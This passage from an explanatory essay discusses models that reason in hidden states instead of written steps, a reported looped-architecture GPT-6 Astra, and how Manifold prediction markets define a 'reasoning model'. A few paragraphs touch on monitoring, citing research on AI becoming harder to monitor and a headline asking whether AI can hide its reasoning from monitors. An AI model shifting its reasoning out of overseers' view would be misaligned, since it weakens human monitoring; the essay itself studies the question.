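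A single pass also adds little sequential computation. If the theory of written steps is right, 256 vectors produced at once should help much less with a long chain of calculations than 256 tokens produced one after another.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

No leading public model is known to reason only in hidden states. The closest candidate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny this but said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Fortune (2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden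 Reasoning*, treats the architecture as a rumour.

Even if the report is correct and Astra uses loops, it evidently still writes a chain of thought, because OpenAI's safety overview of the model discusses how well monitors can read it. Pachocki's figure also implies a limit on what the loops can do. In the theory, a network that always runs its layers twice counts as a network with twice the depth, so it still needs written steps on long enough serial problems.

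Astra can nevertheless solve unusually hard mathematics problems without written working. In research for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a problem models could solve this way. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes. Looping could explain part of this jump, but so could a larger network or better training.

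### Two definitions from a prediction site

Few definitions of "reasoning model" say what to do with such systems. Two exceptions come from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, because a bet needs rules for deciding who has won. One market, *SOTA AI at EOY 2026 a reasoning model?*, concerns the best systems at the end of 2026. The other, a Manifold market on when the last leading reasoning model will have been replaced by something else, covers a series of dates up to 2030. Their criteria are similar but differ in two important ways:

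| Condition | End-of-2026 market | Series of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The system takes in and produces language | Same |
| Computation | It can use more than one forward pass before its final output, and more computation can improve its performance | It has had "significant training" in doing this |
| Artifact | The computation leaves something in a format people can read, or that someone can translate into one | The computation leaves any artifact, including a list of activations |
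| Coconut | Counts if some method can translate its thoughts into text | Counts |

A chat model told to think step by step in ordinary text meets the computation condition for the end-of-2026 market. The other market requires significant training in using extra computation, so the model meets that market's condition only if its usual post-training counts as such training.

The requirement for a readable artifact concerns only format, so text whose real meaning is hidden from people still meets it. Rows of dots would presumably pass. Whether a latent model meets the requirement depends on the tools available to decode its hidden states. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's first thought on a word problem often decoded to possible intermediate results, and LOTUS's hidden states decode to most of the written steps. Jiang and colleagues trained their vectors only to produce good answers, so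 those vectors may not decode to readable text. If someone later found a way to decode them, the same model would become a reasoning model without any change to its weights.

Accepting any artifact avoids this problem, but the condition then rules out almost no models, since every neural network produces activations. Reasoning models would differ from others almost entirely by the training condition.

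Both sets of rules also fit Coconut better than recurrent depth. Coconut runs the whole network once for each thought, but Geiping and colleagues' model can loop 32 times within one forward pass. Read literally, the requirement for more than one pass excludes that model if it answers straight away. The wording of a related market, *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, suits loops better. It defines "neuralese" as reasoning in activations instead of tokens, and the test is whether an activation can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming something discrete, such as a token. A model with a small fixed number of loops, which Astra may be, would not clearly qualify.

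### What each view has to change

On the token view as Li and Raschka state it, a model that writes nothing before its answer isn't a reasoning model, however much it computes. Defenders of this view could extend the word "token" to cover continuous thoughts, as Hao and colleagues do when they report that Coconut used 8.2 tokens per GSM8K problem, six of them thoughts, compared with 25.0 for written steps. But a recurrent-depth model's loop adds nothing to the sequence, so the model has no extra tokens to count under any definition.

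The alternative, the revised token view, requires only useful computation that can vary in amount. Geiping and colleagues' model meets this requirement because more loops improve its answers. LOTUS and the system from Jiang and colleagues are less clear cases because they use a fixed amount of latent computation on every question. If the amount didn't have to be variable, any deeper network would count as a better reasoner simply because it computes more.

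The prompting view explains this kind of reasoning less well, since no prompt can make an ordinary model feed its hidden states back in as input. In its favor, a program can change the number of loops without changing any weights, but the loops help only because of how the model was built and trained.

The looser training view, which requires that a model has learned to write intermediate tokens that improve its answers, needs a smaller change. Replacing "write intermediate tokens" with "use extra computation before answering" would include Coconut and LOTUS, which learned from written solutions, and Jiang and colleagues' system, which also received rewards for correct answers.

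The definition must then say what the training has to aim at. Geiping and colleagues trained their model only to predict text, with a varying number of loops. If learning to benefit from extra computation is enough, their model was a reasoning model as soon as its pre-training ended, and so is any base model that has learned to use its loops. If the training must aim at solving problems correctly, their model is a base model with an unusual architecture, even though it can answer better when it uses more computation.
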